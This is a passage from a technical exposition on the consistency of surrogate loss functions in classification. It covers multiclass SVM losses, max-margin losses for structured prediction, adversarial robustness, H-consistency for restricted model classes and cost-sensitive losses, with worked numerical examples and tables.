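The best ranking ties classes 1 and 2. It is represented by the scores (0, 0, −1), which have Weston–Watkins losses of 1, 1 and 4 for classes 1, 2 and 3. Minimizing this surrogate excludes class 3 but leaves the other two tied, which is why it is inconsistent for the error rate. With three classes, the tie occurs whenever the top two both have probabilities strictly between one third and one half. At probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best ranking puts class 1 alone at the top, so minimizing the Weston–Watkins loss identifies the most probable class, while minimizing the Crammer–Singer loss does not.

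Wang and Scott were partly trying to explain why an inconsistent surrogate can work well in practice. Doğan and colleagues had compared nine multiclass support vector machines and recommended Weston–Watkins, which is inconsistent, because it was accurate overall and needed relatively little computation. The consistent Lee–Lin–Wahba version failed in their low-dimensional simulations even without label noise. Its consistency guarantee does not apply there, because low-dimensional features restrict the functions that training can reach.

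Both results are examples of what Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner called an embedding in 2019. A discrete loss is one with finitely many possible predictions. A surrogate embeds a discrete loss if each prediction corresponds to a score vector that has the same losses and is optimal for the same class probabilities. Wang and Scott use the 2019 paper's theorem that a convex piecewise-linear surrogate is calibrated for any discrete loss it embeds.

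Every convex surrogate that is bounded below and made of finitely many linear pieces embeds some discrete loss. The pieces divide the space of scores into finitely many flat-sided regions, and the expected loss is linear on each region whatever the class probabilities are. The set of minimizers therefore always includes a whole region, or a whole face, edge or corner of one. If we pick one score vector from the interior of each of these, we get a finite list that contains a minimizer for every set of class probabilities. The embedded loss has the listed vectors as its possible predictions and their surrogate values as its losses.

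The embedded loss describes what minimization would produce with unlimited data and unrestricted functions, but it is little guide to what the designers wanted. The abstention result appeared fourteen years after the Crammer–Singer loss, which people had been using to name a class for every input. Even a surrogate that ignores the scores altogether embeds a discrete loss, one with a single possible prediction. Since an embedded loss always exists, finding one is no evidence that anybody chose the surrogate for its sake. In practice, the abstention result helps users interpret the scores. Someone who trains with the Crammer–Singer loss and always predicts the top class is using a combination that is inconsistent for the error rate, and a small lead for that class may mean that no class is dominant.

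### One construction, consistent for some targets only

The Crammer–Singer loss belongs to a family in which the target loss L appears inside the surrogate. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2021), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, study this max-margin loss:

the largest value of L(y, j) + u_j − u_y over all outputs j.

If L is the zero-one loss, this is the Crammer–Singer loss. People also use it for structured prediction, where the output is, for example, a sequence or a graph, and some mistakes are worse than others.

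Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that, with more than two outputs, the max-margin loss can be consistent for L only if L is a distance and any three outputs have a common meeting point. A meeting point is an output z (possibly one of the three) that lies on a shortest path between each pair, so that L(a, b) = L(a, z) + L(z, b) for all three pairs. The zero-one loss violates this condition because any two different outputs are at distance 1. A meeting point for a and b would therefore have to be a or b, and no output belongs to all three pairs.

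Star ratings satisfy the condition if L is the absolute difference between the true and predicted ratings, because the middle of any three ratings is their meeting point. Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove consistency for this loss and for every other distance along a tree.

Suppose ratings of 1, 2 and 3 stars have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Predicting 2 stars has the lowest expected absolute difference, 0.7. If each rating's score is minus its distance from 2, the max-margin loss is twice the absolute difference, so its expected value is 1.4. A tie has a higher expected loss, 1.7, so the construction succeeds for this target. It fails for the zero-one loss on the same probabilities, because the tie had an expected loss of 1, lower than the 1.2 for the scores that represent class 1.

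It is not known whether the meeting-point condition is also sufficient. The squared difference between ratings is not a distance, so the max-margin loss is inconsistent for it. Nowak-Vila and colleagues describe a more complicated max-min version that is consistent for every L but, unlike the max-margin loss, does not reduce to the ordinary hinge loss when there are two labels.

So whether a surrogate is consistent depends on the link and the target. In *Unifying Lower Bounds on Prediction Dimension of Consistent Convex Surrogates*, Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2021) allow the target to be either a loss or a statistic of the labels, such as the variance. No loss function has the variance as its minimizer, but a surrogate can still be consistent for it, in the sense that minimizing the surrogate and applying a link gives estimates that converge to the true variance. Consistency for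 a target loss is the special case where the statistic is the best prediction under that loss.

### Some targets need many scores

The target loss also determines how many scores a convex surrogate needs to be calibrated. Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014), in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices*, define the convex calibration dimension of a target loss as the smallest number of real-valued scores per input for which some convex surrogate is calibrated.

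A consistent convex surrogate for the error rate with n classes needs at least n − 1 scores. Far fewer are enough if the classifier can abstain at a loss of ½. Ramaswamy and colleagues construct a convex surrogate for that target with log₂ n scores, rounded up. Each class gets a code of plus and minus signs. The classifier predicts the class whose code matches the signs of the scores, and it abstains if any score is too close to zero. With 1,024 classes, this surrogate uses 10 scores, compared with 1,023 for the error rate.

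Ranking can be harder than either. A search engine commonly learns one score for each of r documents and sorts the documents by score. This approach can be consistent for the ranking metric NDCG. Two other common targets are pairwise disagreement, which counts pairs of documents in the wrong order, and mean average precision, which finds the share of relevant documents among those ranked down to each relevant document and averages these shares. Calauzènes and colleagues proved in 2012 that no convex surrogate is consistent for either target when the documents are sorted by r learned scores.

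Ramaswamy and Agarwal strengthen this result by showing that any consistent convex surrogate for these two targets needs a number of scores that grows at least in proportion to r², whatever link we use. For pairwise disagreement, this is roughly because the best ranking depends on a separate probability for each of the r(r − 1)/2 pairs of documents.

A team that evaluates rankings by pairwise disagreement or mean average precision therefore has to give up convexity, consistency or the convenience of one score per document, and a better choice of convex function would not remove this trade-off.

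### Errors under attack

With two labels, changing the target loss can make every convex surrogate inconsistent. Suppose an adversary may move each input by up to ε before the classifier sees it. The adversarial error counts an example as wrong if any input within ε of it would get the wrong label. Adversarial training replaces this count with the largest surrogate loss over those same inputs.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives consistency conditions for a continuous loss φ that never increases with the margin and tends to zero as the margin grows. As before, H(η) is the lowest conditional surrogate risk at η. Such a loss is consistent for the ordinary error rate if and only if H(η) < φ(0) for every η other than ½. For the adversarial error, the condition is H(½) < φ(0), by an earlier theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed. This means that when both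 labels are equally likely, some score must have a strictly lower conditional surrogate risk than a score of zero.

No convex loss satisfies this condition, because at η = ½ a score of a has an expected loss of ½φ(a) + ½φ(−a), which is never below φ(0) when φ is convex. Meunier and colleagues showed in 2022 that the resulting failure does occur.

The standard counterexample spreads both labels evenly over a ball of radius ε, so η is ½ everywhere. Let f equal −1/n at the centre and 1/n elsewhere. The adversary can move any example labelled +1 to the centre and any example labelled −1 off the centre, so f is wrong on every example, while a constant classifier is wrong on only half. Yet the adversarial surrogate risk of f is φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0), the lowest possible risk when φ is convex. For example, the hinge loss gives f a risk of 1 + 1/n, and the minimum is 1. As n grows, the excess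 surrogate risk therefore goes to zero, but the excess adversarial error stays at ½.

The losses that pass the test penalize scores near zero. One is the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays at 0 beyond that. At η = ½, its expected value is ½ for a score of ρ and 1 for a score of 0. The drawback of such losses is that they are not convex.

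Frank proves bounds on how quickly the adversarial error approaches its minimum. For every adversarially consistent loss,

adversarial excess ≤ 2.62 × surrogate excess / (φ(0) − H(½)),

where 2.62 is (3 + √5)/2 and both excesses are adversarial. The constant may be larger than necessary. For the ρ-margin loss, this bound multiplies the surrogate excess by 5.2, but an earlier result of Frank's shows that a factor of 1 is enough.

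No bound for a convex loss can cover all distributions, but Frank obtains bounds for particular ones. These bounds depend on the label probabilities after an optimal attack has moved the inputs. If those probabilities all differ from ½ by at least α, the linear bound holds with H(½ − α) in place of H(½). For the hinge loss with α = ¼, this again gives a factor of 5.2. Low noise in the original data isn't sufficient, because an attack can move examples with different labels to the same place.

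One of Frank's examples has two equally common classes with normally distributed inputs that have the same spread but different means. The optimal attack moves each distribution towards the other by ε. A bound for convex losses applies as long as 2ε is smaller than the distance between the means, though it weakens as 2ε approaches that distance. Once the attack can make the distributions coincide, the best robust classifier is no longer essentially unique, and convex losses are inconsistent. Frank describes the ball counterexample as atypical, and for inputs with a probability density, consistency fails only when the best robust classifier is not essentially unique. A convex loss may therefore be adequate in practice for weak attacks on well-separated classes, but unreliable for strong attacks.

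### When an inconsistent surrogate is the better choice

A consistent surrogate can still be useless for learning. *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2017) shows this for structured prediction, where the number k of possible outputs can be enormous. For instance, a sequence of 20 yes-or-no labels has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible values.

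They analyse a quadratic surrogate that trains each output's score to equal minus the loss of predicting that output. If the true output is y, the surrogate is

(1/2k) × the sum over all outputs c of (u_c + L(c, y))².

At the surrogate's minimum, each output's score is minus its expected loss, so the output with the highest score is the best prediction. When the scores are unrestricted, this surrogate is consistent for every target loss L.

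For the zero-one loss, however, the surrogate's calibration function is only ε²/(4k), where ε is now the excess target risk. The worst case is an input with two possible outputs whose probabilities differ by ε. Moving each of their scores by ε/2 creates a tie and can lead to the wrong choice, but the surrogate averages the squared errors over all k scores, so these two small errors barely increase it. Guaranteeing an excess error of at most 0.1 on the 20-label sequences requires a surrogate excess below about 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

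The problem becomes manageable if L is instead the share of the 20 labels that are wrong, and each sequence's score is a sum of separate scores for its labels. The calibration function is then ε²/(8 × 20), so a surrogate excess of about 0.00006 is enough for the same ε.

The case for an inconsistent surrogate comes from target losses between these extremes. Suppose a million outputs fall into ten equal blocks. Predicting an output in the wrong block gives a loss of 1, and predicting the wrong output in the right block gives a loss of only 0.1. We could train a separate score for each output, which is consistent, or train one score per block. Block scores cannot distinguish outputs within a block, so that surrogate is inconsistent.

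Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018), in *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, give a bound that covers this example. The table shows how small the surrogate excess must be to guarantee a target excess below 0.2:

| Scores | Required surrogate excess | Lowest target excess the method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One per output | at most 0.00000002 | 0 |
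| One per block | about 0.0005 | 0.1 |

The inconsistent method tolerates a surrogate excess about 25,000 times larger than the consistent one does. In Osokin and colleagues' analysis of stochastic gradient descent, the number of training steps sufficient to reach this tolerance grows with its inverse square, and each step uses a new example. If an excess of 0.1 is acceptable, the inconsistent method may reach it with a feasible amount of data when the consistent one has no useful guarantee.

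This compares worst-case guarantees, and the consistent method may do much better on real data. The analysis also assumes that the class of functions contains the surrogate's minimizer. The advantage depends on the target loss being small for mistakes within a block. If that loss were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the shared scores would guarantee little.

Osokin and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of consistency with a level. A surrogate is consistent up to level ℓ if its calibration function is positive for every target excess above ℓ. Level 0 is ordinary consistency. (They measure the target excess from the best result that the allowed scores can achieve. Struminsky and colleagues measure it from the best result of any scores, which gives the 0.1 in the table.)

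The same measure applies to the Crammer–Singer loss. Suppose a classifier predicts a class whose probability is ε below that of the most likely class. If ε is above ½, the most likely class must be dominant, and the prediction has a surrogate excess of at least 2ε − 1. If ε is ½ or less, the surrogate excess can be arbitrarily close to zero. For instance, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, scores that put class 3 barely ahead are almost optimal for the surrogate but give an excess error of 0.47. The Crammer–Singer loss is therefore consistent for the error rate up to level ½. Without further assumptions about the class probabilities, minimizing it is guaranteed to rule out only the worst predictions, those with ε above ½.

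Mean average precision is a more practical case for accepting some inconsistency. For ranking r documents, Struminsky and colleagues compare a consistent quadratic surrogate with r(r + 1)/2 parameters and an inconsistent one with r parameters. For 100 documents, that is 5,050 parameters against 100. With the larger set, finding the best ranking for a new query means solving a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard in general. The smaller set only requires sorting. For five documents, they computed that the smaller version is consistent up to a level of about 0.08, on a loss that runs from 0 to 1. This level rises with the number of documents, so the smaller version is less accurate for long lists, where it saves the most computation.

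## Does consistency hold when the model class is restricted?

When training searches only a class H of scoring functions, it can at best achieve an error rate close to the lowest in H. *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification* (Long and Servedio, 2013) defines consistency relative to that lowest rate. A surrogate is H-consistent if, for every distribution and every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that any function in H whose surrogate risk is within δ of the lowest in H has an error rate within ε of the lowest in H.

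H-consistency is the same as Bayes consistency when the model class H contains all measurable functions. For smaller classes, Bayes consistency does not imply H-consistency. The proof of the ψ inequality treats each input separately. Linear functions don't allow this, because changing a weight to lower the loss on one example also changes the scores of the others.

### One weight and a few distant points

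Let H be the functions f(x) = wx, with a single weight w. Suppose 80% of the data is at x = 1 and 20% at x = −10, and every label is +1. Any positive w gets the first group right and the second wrong, for an error rate of 0.2. Any negative w does the opposite and has an error rate of 0.8. The best error rate in the class is therefore 0.2.

The hinge risk is

0.8·max(0, 1 − w) + 0.2·max(0, 1 + 10w).

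For w between −0.1 and 1, both terms are positive and the risk is 1 + 1.2w, which falls as w decreases. Below −0.1, the second term is zero and the first keeps growing as w decreases. The minimum is therefore at w = −0.1, where the hinge risk is 0.88 and the error rate is 0.8. More data would not help, because w = −0.1 exactly minimizes the hinge risk on the true distribution.

Other convex calibrated losses make the same mistake. For a margin loss φ, the surrogate risk of wx is the average of φ(w·yx), and its slope at w = 0 is

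φ′(0)·E[yx].

Here E[yx] = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. A convex calibrated loss has φ′(0) < 0, so the slope of the risk at w = 0, which is φ′(0)E[yx], is positive. Some negative w therefore has a lower risk than w = 0. The risk is also convex in w, so it never falls below its tangent line at w = 0, and every positive w has a higher risk than w = 0.

| Loss | Minimizing w | Surrogate risk there | Surrogate risk at w = 0 | Error rate of the minimizer |
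|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −0.100 | 0.880 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Logistic | −0.131 | 0.656 | 0.693 | 0.8 |
| Exponential | −0.083 | 0.956 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Squared | −0.058 | 0.931 | 1 | 0.8 |

In this class, minimizing a convex calibrated loss selects the sign of the average of yx, while the error rate depends only on which sign of yx is more common. These signs can differ when a minority of points is far from zero, because distance from zero affects the average but not the count.

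The sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(m), which is calibrated but not convex, has its lowest risk when w is positive, which is the correct sign. Its risk approaches 0.4 as w grows, while the best negative weight, about −0.10, has a risk of 0.93. But at w = 0 the risk still falls as w decreases, so gradient descent started there would move to the local minimum at about −0.10 and stop.

None of this contradicts the Bayes consistency theorem. A constant score of 1 has zero hinge risk here, so the hinge minimizer in the restricted class has a surrogate excess of 0.88 relative to all measurable functions. The ψ inequality bounds the target excess by 0.88, and the actual value is 0.8.

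Adding a constant term, so that f(x) = wx + b, would solve this example, since w = 0 and b = 1 classifies every point correctly. Ben-David and colleagues give a symmetric version that a constant term does not solve. Suppose 49% of examples are at x = 0.01 with label +1 and 49% are at x = −0.01 with label −1. The remaining 2% are divided between x = −1 with label +1 and x = 1 with label −1. A positive w with b = 0 has an error rate of 2%. But E[yx] is 0.98 × 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.0102, so the minimizing weight is negative. The hinge minimizer is w = −1 and b = 0, which misclassifies 98% of the data. Ben-David and colleagues adjust the proportions and distances to show that, for every convex loss, the minimizer's error rate can be arbitrarily close to 1 while some linear predictor's is arbitrarily close to zero.

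### A guarantee that depends on the margin

In the last example, the good classifier separates most of the data only barely, with points 0.01 from the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues show that a wider gap limits the error that can result from minimizing the hinge risk. They take inputs of length at most 1 and suppose that some linear predictor, with a weight vector of length at most B, has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of the examples. The examples that meet this margin are at least 1/B from the boundary. The predictor that minimizes the hinge risk then has an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν.

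The good predictor has no hinge loss on examples with a margin of at least 1. Its scores are between −B and B, so its loss on each remaining example is at most B + 1, and its hinge risk is at most (B + 1)ν. The minimizer's hinge risk is no higher. Since the hinge loss is never below the zero-one loss, the minimizer's zero-one risk is also at most (B + 1)ν.

If B = 10 and ν = 1%, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 11%. In the example with points 0.01 from the boundary, B is at least 100 and ν is at least 2%, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

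No convex loss can do much better than the hinge loss in the worst case. For each convex loss, Ben-David and colleagues construct data on which the minimizer's error rate is at least (B + 1)ν/2, or one half if that is smaller. The hinge loss is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible convex loss by this measure. Some other losses are much worse when B is large. When B = 1,000 and ν = 0.001%, the hinge loss guarantees an error rate of at most 1%, but on some data the squared hinge loss gives at least 7.8% and the exponential loss at least 12.5%. This is because the squared hinge loss penalizes large negative margins quadratically and the exponential loss penalizes them exponentially. The lower bound for the logistic loss grows only linearly with B, and Ben-David and colleagues consider this loss similar to the hinge loss.

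This bound is weaker than H-consistency because, even with unlimited data and perfect minimization, it allows an error rate about B times that of a good linear predictor. But it holds even when the Bayes classifier is not linear.

### Restricting decisions and restricting scores

Sometimes a rule about the decisions restricts the class. A hospital might require that if patients at one level of severity get a treatment, those at higher levels get it too. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) study such rules in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*. The rules can also come from demands for fairness or simplicity. The best permitted classifier may then be worse than the Bayes classifier for reasons unrelated to the data.

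Suppose 20% of patients are at level 0, 50% at level 1 and 30% at level 2, with probabilities of benefiting of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. The Bayes classifier would treat only levels 0 and 2, a combination the rule forbids. For each permitted set of levels, the table gives the lowest surrogate risk that scores with the required signs can achieve.

| Patients treated | Error rate | Hinge risk | Logistic risk |
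|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.652 |
| Level 2 only | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.542 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.583 |
| Everyone | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.509 |

Minimizing the hinge risk selects only level 2 for treatment, which is the best permitted choice, but minimizing the logistic risk selects everyone. Treating only level 2 is wrong for patients at level 0, and treating everyone is wrong for those at level 1. With the hinge loss, a wrong sign adds |2η − 1| per patient to the risk, which is 0.8 at level 0 and 0.4 at level 1, the same as for the error rate. With the logistic loss, it adds ψ(0.8) = 0.368 and ψ(0.4) = 0.082, so an error at level 0 counts more than four times as much as one at level 1, instead of twice as much.

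Kitagawa and colleagues prove that a calibrated loss ranks all sets of decisions in the same order as the error rate, on every distribution, exactly when the extra surrogate risk from a wrong sign is proportional to |2η − 1|. This result resembles the universal equivalence of Nguyen and colleagues, but it applies to restricted decisions instead of compressed inputs. Hinge losses satisfy the condition, and so does the nonconvex sigmoid loss, although Kitagawa and colleagues describe hinge losses as the only ones that do. For any loss that satisfies it, the excess error over the best permitted classifier is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk within the class.

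This result requires scores that are restricted only in sign. The class of such functions generally isn't convex, so minimizing even a convex loss over it may be hard. Practical methods also restrict the form of the scores. Suppose the hospital uses linear scores a + bx, where x is the severity level. The hinge minimizer is the constant score 1, so the hospital treats everyone, with an error rate of 40%. A linear score can separate level 2 from the rest, but the score at level 1 must be halfway between the other two. Scores of −1 at level 1 and +1 at level 2 therefore force a score of −3 at level 0, where 90% of patients would benefit, and this raises the hinge risk to 1.08, compared with 0.80 for the constant. Although the hinge loss ranks the permitted decisions correctly, minimizing it over linear scores doesn't find the best one.

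Other restrictions are harmless. If the class consists of all non-decreasing functions with values between −1 and 1, the hinge minimizer gives the scores −1, −1 and 1, which are right for this problem. Kitagawa and colleagues give two sufficient conditions:

- For every function in the class, the inputs that score above any given level form a permitted set.
- For every permitted set, the class contains the function that is +1 on the set and −1 elsewhere.

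This is because a function with values between −1 and 1 is an average of such two-valued functions, one for each level. On that range the hinge risk is linear in the score, so the function's hinge risk is the same average of theirs, and the hinge risk of each two-valued function is twice its error rate. No function in the class can therefore have a lower hinge risk than the best two-valued one.

Even this guarantee covers only exact minimizers. Kitagawa and colleagues give an example with two equally common inputs, 1 and 2, which always have the labels +1 and −1 respectively. Among non-decreasing functions, every constant between −1 and 1 achieves the minimum hinge risk of 1 and the lowest possible error rate of one half. A function that scores input 1 at −1/n and input 2 at 1/n has a hinge risk of 1 + 1/n, which approaches the minimum as n grows, but it misclassifies both inputs. The hinge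 loss is therefore not H-consistent for this class, even though exact minimization always selects one of its most accurate classifiers.

### When some function in the class makes no mistakes

In all these examples, no function in the class could label the data perfectly. Long and Servedio propose a less demanding test, realizable H-consistency, which requires a surrogate to be H-consistent only on distributions that some member of H labels without error.

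With two labels, the hinge, logistic and exponential losses pass if H is closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying a function in H by a constant gives another function in H. If a function in H makes no mistakes, all its margins are positive, so multiplying it by larger and larger constants brings its surrogate risk towards zero. Each of these losses is at least a fixed positive constant whenever the predicted label is wrong, so a function with near-zero surrogate risk rarely makes mistakes.

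The squared loss (1 − m)² does not pass, because it rises again for margins above 1. Suppose 40% of the data is at x = 0 with label −1, 10% at x = 0.1 with label +1, and 50% at x = 1 with label +1. A threshold at 0.05 makes no mistakes. Among functions wx + b, the squared loss has its minimum at 1.69x − 0.66, which is negative at x = 0.1 and gets that 10% wrong. (Ben-David and colleagues state that on separable data every convex calibrated loss leads linear predictors to zero error. This example is an exception, since the squared loss is convex and calibrated.)

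With more than two classes, a widely used Bayes-consistent loss fails the test even though it doesn't penalize large margins. Long and Servedio noticed this in an experiment. They drew inputs at random from a sphere in 100 dimensions and assigned each to one of 10 classes by the highest of 10 linear scores, so a linear classifier could label every input correctly. The weight vectors of the 10 classes all lay in one plane, which made some classes similar to each other. For each of five random sets of weights, they trained linear classifiers on 10,000 examples and tested them on another 10,000.

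One of the losses was the one-vs-all logistic loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. If u₁, …, u_K are the scores and y is the true class, it is

ln(1 + e^(−u_y)) + the sum of ln(1 + e^(u_j)) over the other classes j.

The Crammer–Singer loss depends only on the difference between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. It isn't Bayes-consistent, but its average test accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 87.5% for the one-vs-all logistic loss, which is Bayes-consistent. The largest difference that Long and Servedio mention, for one set of weights, was 94.2% compared with 82.6%.

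### Why separate yes-or-no questions go wrong

Both methods ran for a fixed 100 passes over the data, so the experiment alone does not show that the minimum of the one-vs-all loss is at fault. Long and Servedio therefore also prove that the minimizer itself can be bad. They place eight inputs at equal angles around a circle, one for each class. Four common inputs, with probability 1/5 each, alternate with four rare ones, with probability 1/20 each. Giving each class a weight vector that points at its input labels every input correctly.

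In the yes-or-no problem for a rare class, raising the class's score by 1 at its own input also raises it by about 0.71 at each of the two neighbouring inputs, where the answer is no. Each neighbouring input is four times as common as the rare one, so the loss is lowest when the rare class has a small weight vector. At the exact minimum of the one-vs-all logistic loss, a rare class scores about 0.40 at its own input, while each neighbouring class scores about 1.47 there. All four rare inputs therefore get the wrong label, and the error rate is 20%.

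The theorem applies only to linear functions, but it covers a broad family of losses that evaluate the class scores separately, including a quadratic version. Unrestricted functions could give the rare class a high score at its own input without affecting neighbouring inputs.

The Crammer–Singer loss passes the test for any class H that is closed under scaling. If scoring functions in H label everything correctly, the true class always has a positive lead over the others. For any ε > 0, there is a κ > 0 such that the lead is κ or less on at most a share ε/2 of the data. Dividing all the scores by κ makes the lead greater than 1 on the rest of the data, so the loss there is zero. Where the lead was κ or less, it is still positive, so the loss is at most 1. The scaled functions therefore have a surrogate risk of at most ε/2, and any functions within ε/2 of the lowest surrogate risk in H have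 a surrogate risk of at most ε. Their error rate is also at most ε, because the Crammer–Singer loss is never below the zero-one loss.

Long and Servedio point out that the argument works for any continuous, decreasing function of the lead that tends to zero. It also applies to a deep network whose final scores are unbounded. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) gives a bound of this kind for Crammer–Singer-type losses.

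### Changing the scoring functions instead

Zhang and Agarwal (2020) reply in *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* that the contrast between a consistent loss and an inconsistent one is partly misleading. The Crammer–Singer loss is calibrated wherever one class has a probability above one half. This condition always holds on data that some function labels without error, because one class always has probability 1. Both losses in the experiment were therefore calibrated for the data, but they interacted differently with linear scores.

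They trace the problem to the shape of the boundaries. In a linear classifier with several classes, the region assigned to one class is bounded by several flat pieces, one for each neighbouring class. The one-vs-all loss with linear scores uses a single flat boundary to separate each class from all the others, and such a boundary may not exist.

Zhang and Agarwal keep the one-vs-all loss but replace each class's linear score with that score minus the highest linear score among the other classes. The new score is positive exactly when the class has the highest linear score, so each class's binary problem now has the right boundary. The number of parameters stays the same, and the same class has the highest score as before. They prove that minimizing the one-vs-all logistic loss over these functions brings the error rate to zero when a linear classifier can label everything correctly.

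In an example with two features and four classes, the change raised accuracy from 0.886 to 0.986 with the same training data. In a second test with 100 features and 10 classes, the accuracy of the one-vs-all losses with linear scores stayed below the optimum as the sample grew to 40,000 examples, while the modified versions converged to it.

With the repair, the surrogate risk is no longer convex in the weights. The repair could also be described as a change of loss, since a one-vs-all loss applied to leads is a different loss applied to the original linear scores. This fits Long and Servedio's view that what matters is whether the scores compete.

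On real data, the new functions raised the accuracy of the one-vs-all logistic loss on five of seven datasets, with the largest gain from 0.654 to 0.792. On the other two, accuracy fell from 0.694 to 0.661 and from 0.407 to 0.376. Training took two to three times as long as with the Crammer–Singer loss or softmax cross-entropy, which gave comparable accuracy, and Zhang and Agarwal do not necessarily recommend the method in practice. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency* (2020) also notes that the fix doesn't consistently improve results, but judges the explanation an important contribution.

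### Softmax cross-entropy is a different loss

Softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural network classifiers, is easily confused with the one-vs-all logistic loss, since people call both of them logistic. For true class y, softmax cross-entropy is

ln(1 + the sum of e^(−(u_y − u_j)) over the other classes j).

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so raising one score has the same effect as lowering all the others by the same amount. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) prove in *Top-k Classification and Cardinality-Aware Prediction* that it is realizable H-consistent whenever H is closed under scaling. The main step is again to multiply a perfect set of scores by a growing constant, which sends every exponential in the sum to zero.

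In the eight-class example, suppose each weight vector points at its own input and has length 20. The true class then scores about 5.9 higher than its two neighbours, and the cross-entropy is only about 0.006. Longer vectors bring it as close to zero as we like. The one-vs-all loss of the same scores is large, because the neighbouring classes score about 14 at each input and the loss penalizes every positive score of a wrong class, regardless of the true class's score.

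Later papers sometimes fail to distinguish the one-vs-all loss from the softmax loss. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025), in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, write that the 2013 work showed cross-entropy to be inconsistent for linear functions with several classes. That result is about the one-vs-all loss, and the results table in Zhang and Agarwal's paper lists the softmax version as passing the realizable test.

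Whether a loss passes the test also depends on the target. If a prediction counts as correct whenever the true class is among the k highest scores, softmax cross-entropy can fail the test for k above 1. A linear model may always place the true class in the top two without ever giving it the highest score, and scaling up the scores then raises the loss. Researchers still use realizable H-consistency to design losses for newer targets. For example, *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) requires this property of losses for systems that decide whether to answer a question or pass it to one of several experts.

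A surrogate loss that passes the test can still fail when the labels are noisy or the model class is too simple. With two labels, softmax cross-entropy is the logistic loss, which failed in the example with f(x) = wx.

### One model for every cost

If the model can be any measurable function, a single logistic model works for every ratio of misclassification costs, with a different threshold for each. Finocchiaro and colleagues show that this can fail when the model must be linear, even if the best decision boundary is a straight line for every ratio.

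In their example, the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. The feature x₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x₁ is normally distributed with mean y·x₂ and standard deviation x₂. The probability of the label +1 is then

η(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x₁/x₂)).

If a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, the threshold on η(x) is c, as before. The label +1 is then the better one when

x₁ > ½·ln(c/(1 − c))·x₂.

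This boundary is a line through the origin, and its slope depends on c. If a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, c is 1/6 and the rule is x₁ > −0.80x₂. But the log-odds, 2x₁/x₂, are not linear in the features, so no linear model can represent η(x).

Now suppose a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained with cross-entropy. Reversing the signs of both x₁ and y leaves the distribution unchanged but reverses the effect of w₂ on the margin, so w₂ and −w₂ have the same risk. Since the risk is strictly convex, its minimum is at w₂ = 0, and the trained score depends only on x₁. Changing the score's threshold moves the boundary to another value of x₁ but cannot tilt it, whereas the correct boundary is tilted unless the two types of error are weighted equally.

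If the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 5 for a miss, the average loss is 0.30 for the optimal rule and about 0.35 for the best threshold on x₁ alone.

Building the costs into the loss can solve the problem. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove H-consistency for embedding losses, the piecewise-linear surrogates built from a discrete target. Here, the embedding loss is a hinge loss with different weights for the two labels. They assume that H contains the optimal boundary and can approximate the function that is +1 on one side of a boundary and −1 on the other. The minimum surrogate risk within H then equals the minimum over all measurable functions, so Bayes consistency applies despite the restriction.

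To satisfy the second assumption, they pass the linear score through an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1 and becomes steeper as the weights grow. Between −1 and 1, the hinge loss is 1 minus the label times the score, so as a function of the original linear score it is a (weighted) sigmoid loss, which isn't convex. The theorem guarantees that the minimum is in the right place, but gradient descent may not find it, as in the example with one weight.

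Weighted cross-entropy, the more common way to include costs, does not always find the best classifier in a restricted class. Finocchiaro and colleagues give an example with four inputs and c = 0.3 where a linear classifier makes the best decision at every input. The weighted cross-entropy risk is convex with a unique minimum, so it is easy to optimize, but its minimizer mislabels one of the four inputs. That input has η = 0.42, above the threshold of 0.3, but makes up only 5% of the data, so the model fits the more common inputs instead.

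They also compared the losses on their Gaussian example and three public datasets. In German Credit, the task is to identify bad credit risks, and missing one costs five times as much as a false alarm. The other two datasets have three classes each, one covering students' outcomes and the other diabetes status. "Threshold search" takes the model trained with ordinary cross-entropy and adjusts its decision rule to lower its cost on validation data. The table gives the average cost on test data for linear models trained on the larger samples.

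| Data | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with threshold search | Weighted cross-entropy | Embedding loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian example | 0.427 | 0.391 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| German Credit | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| Student Performance | 0.639 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.584 |
| Diabetes | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.675 |

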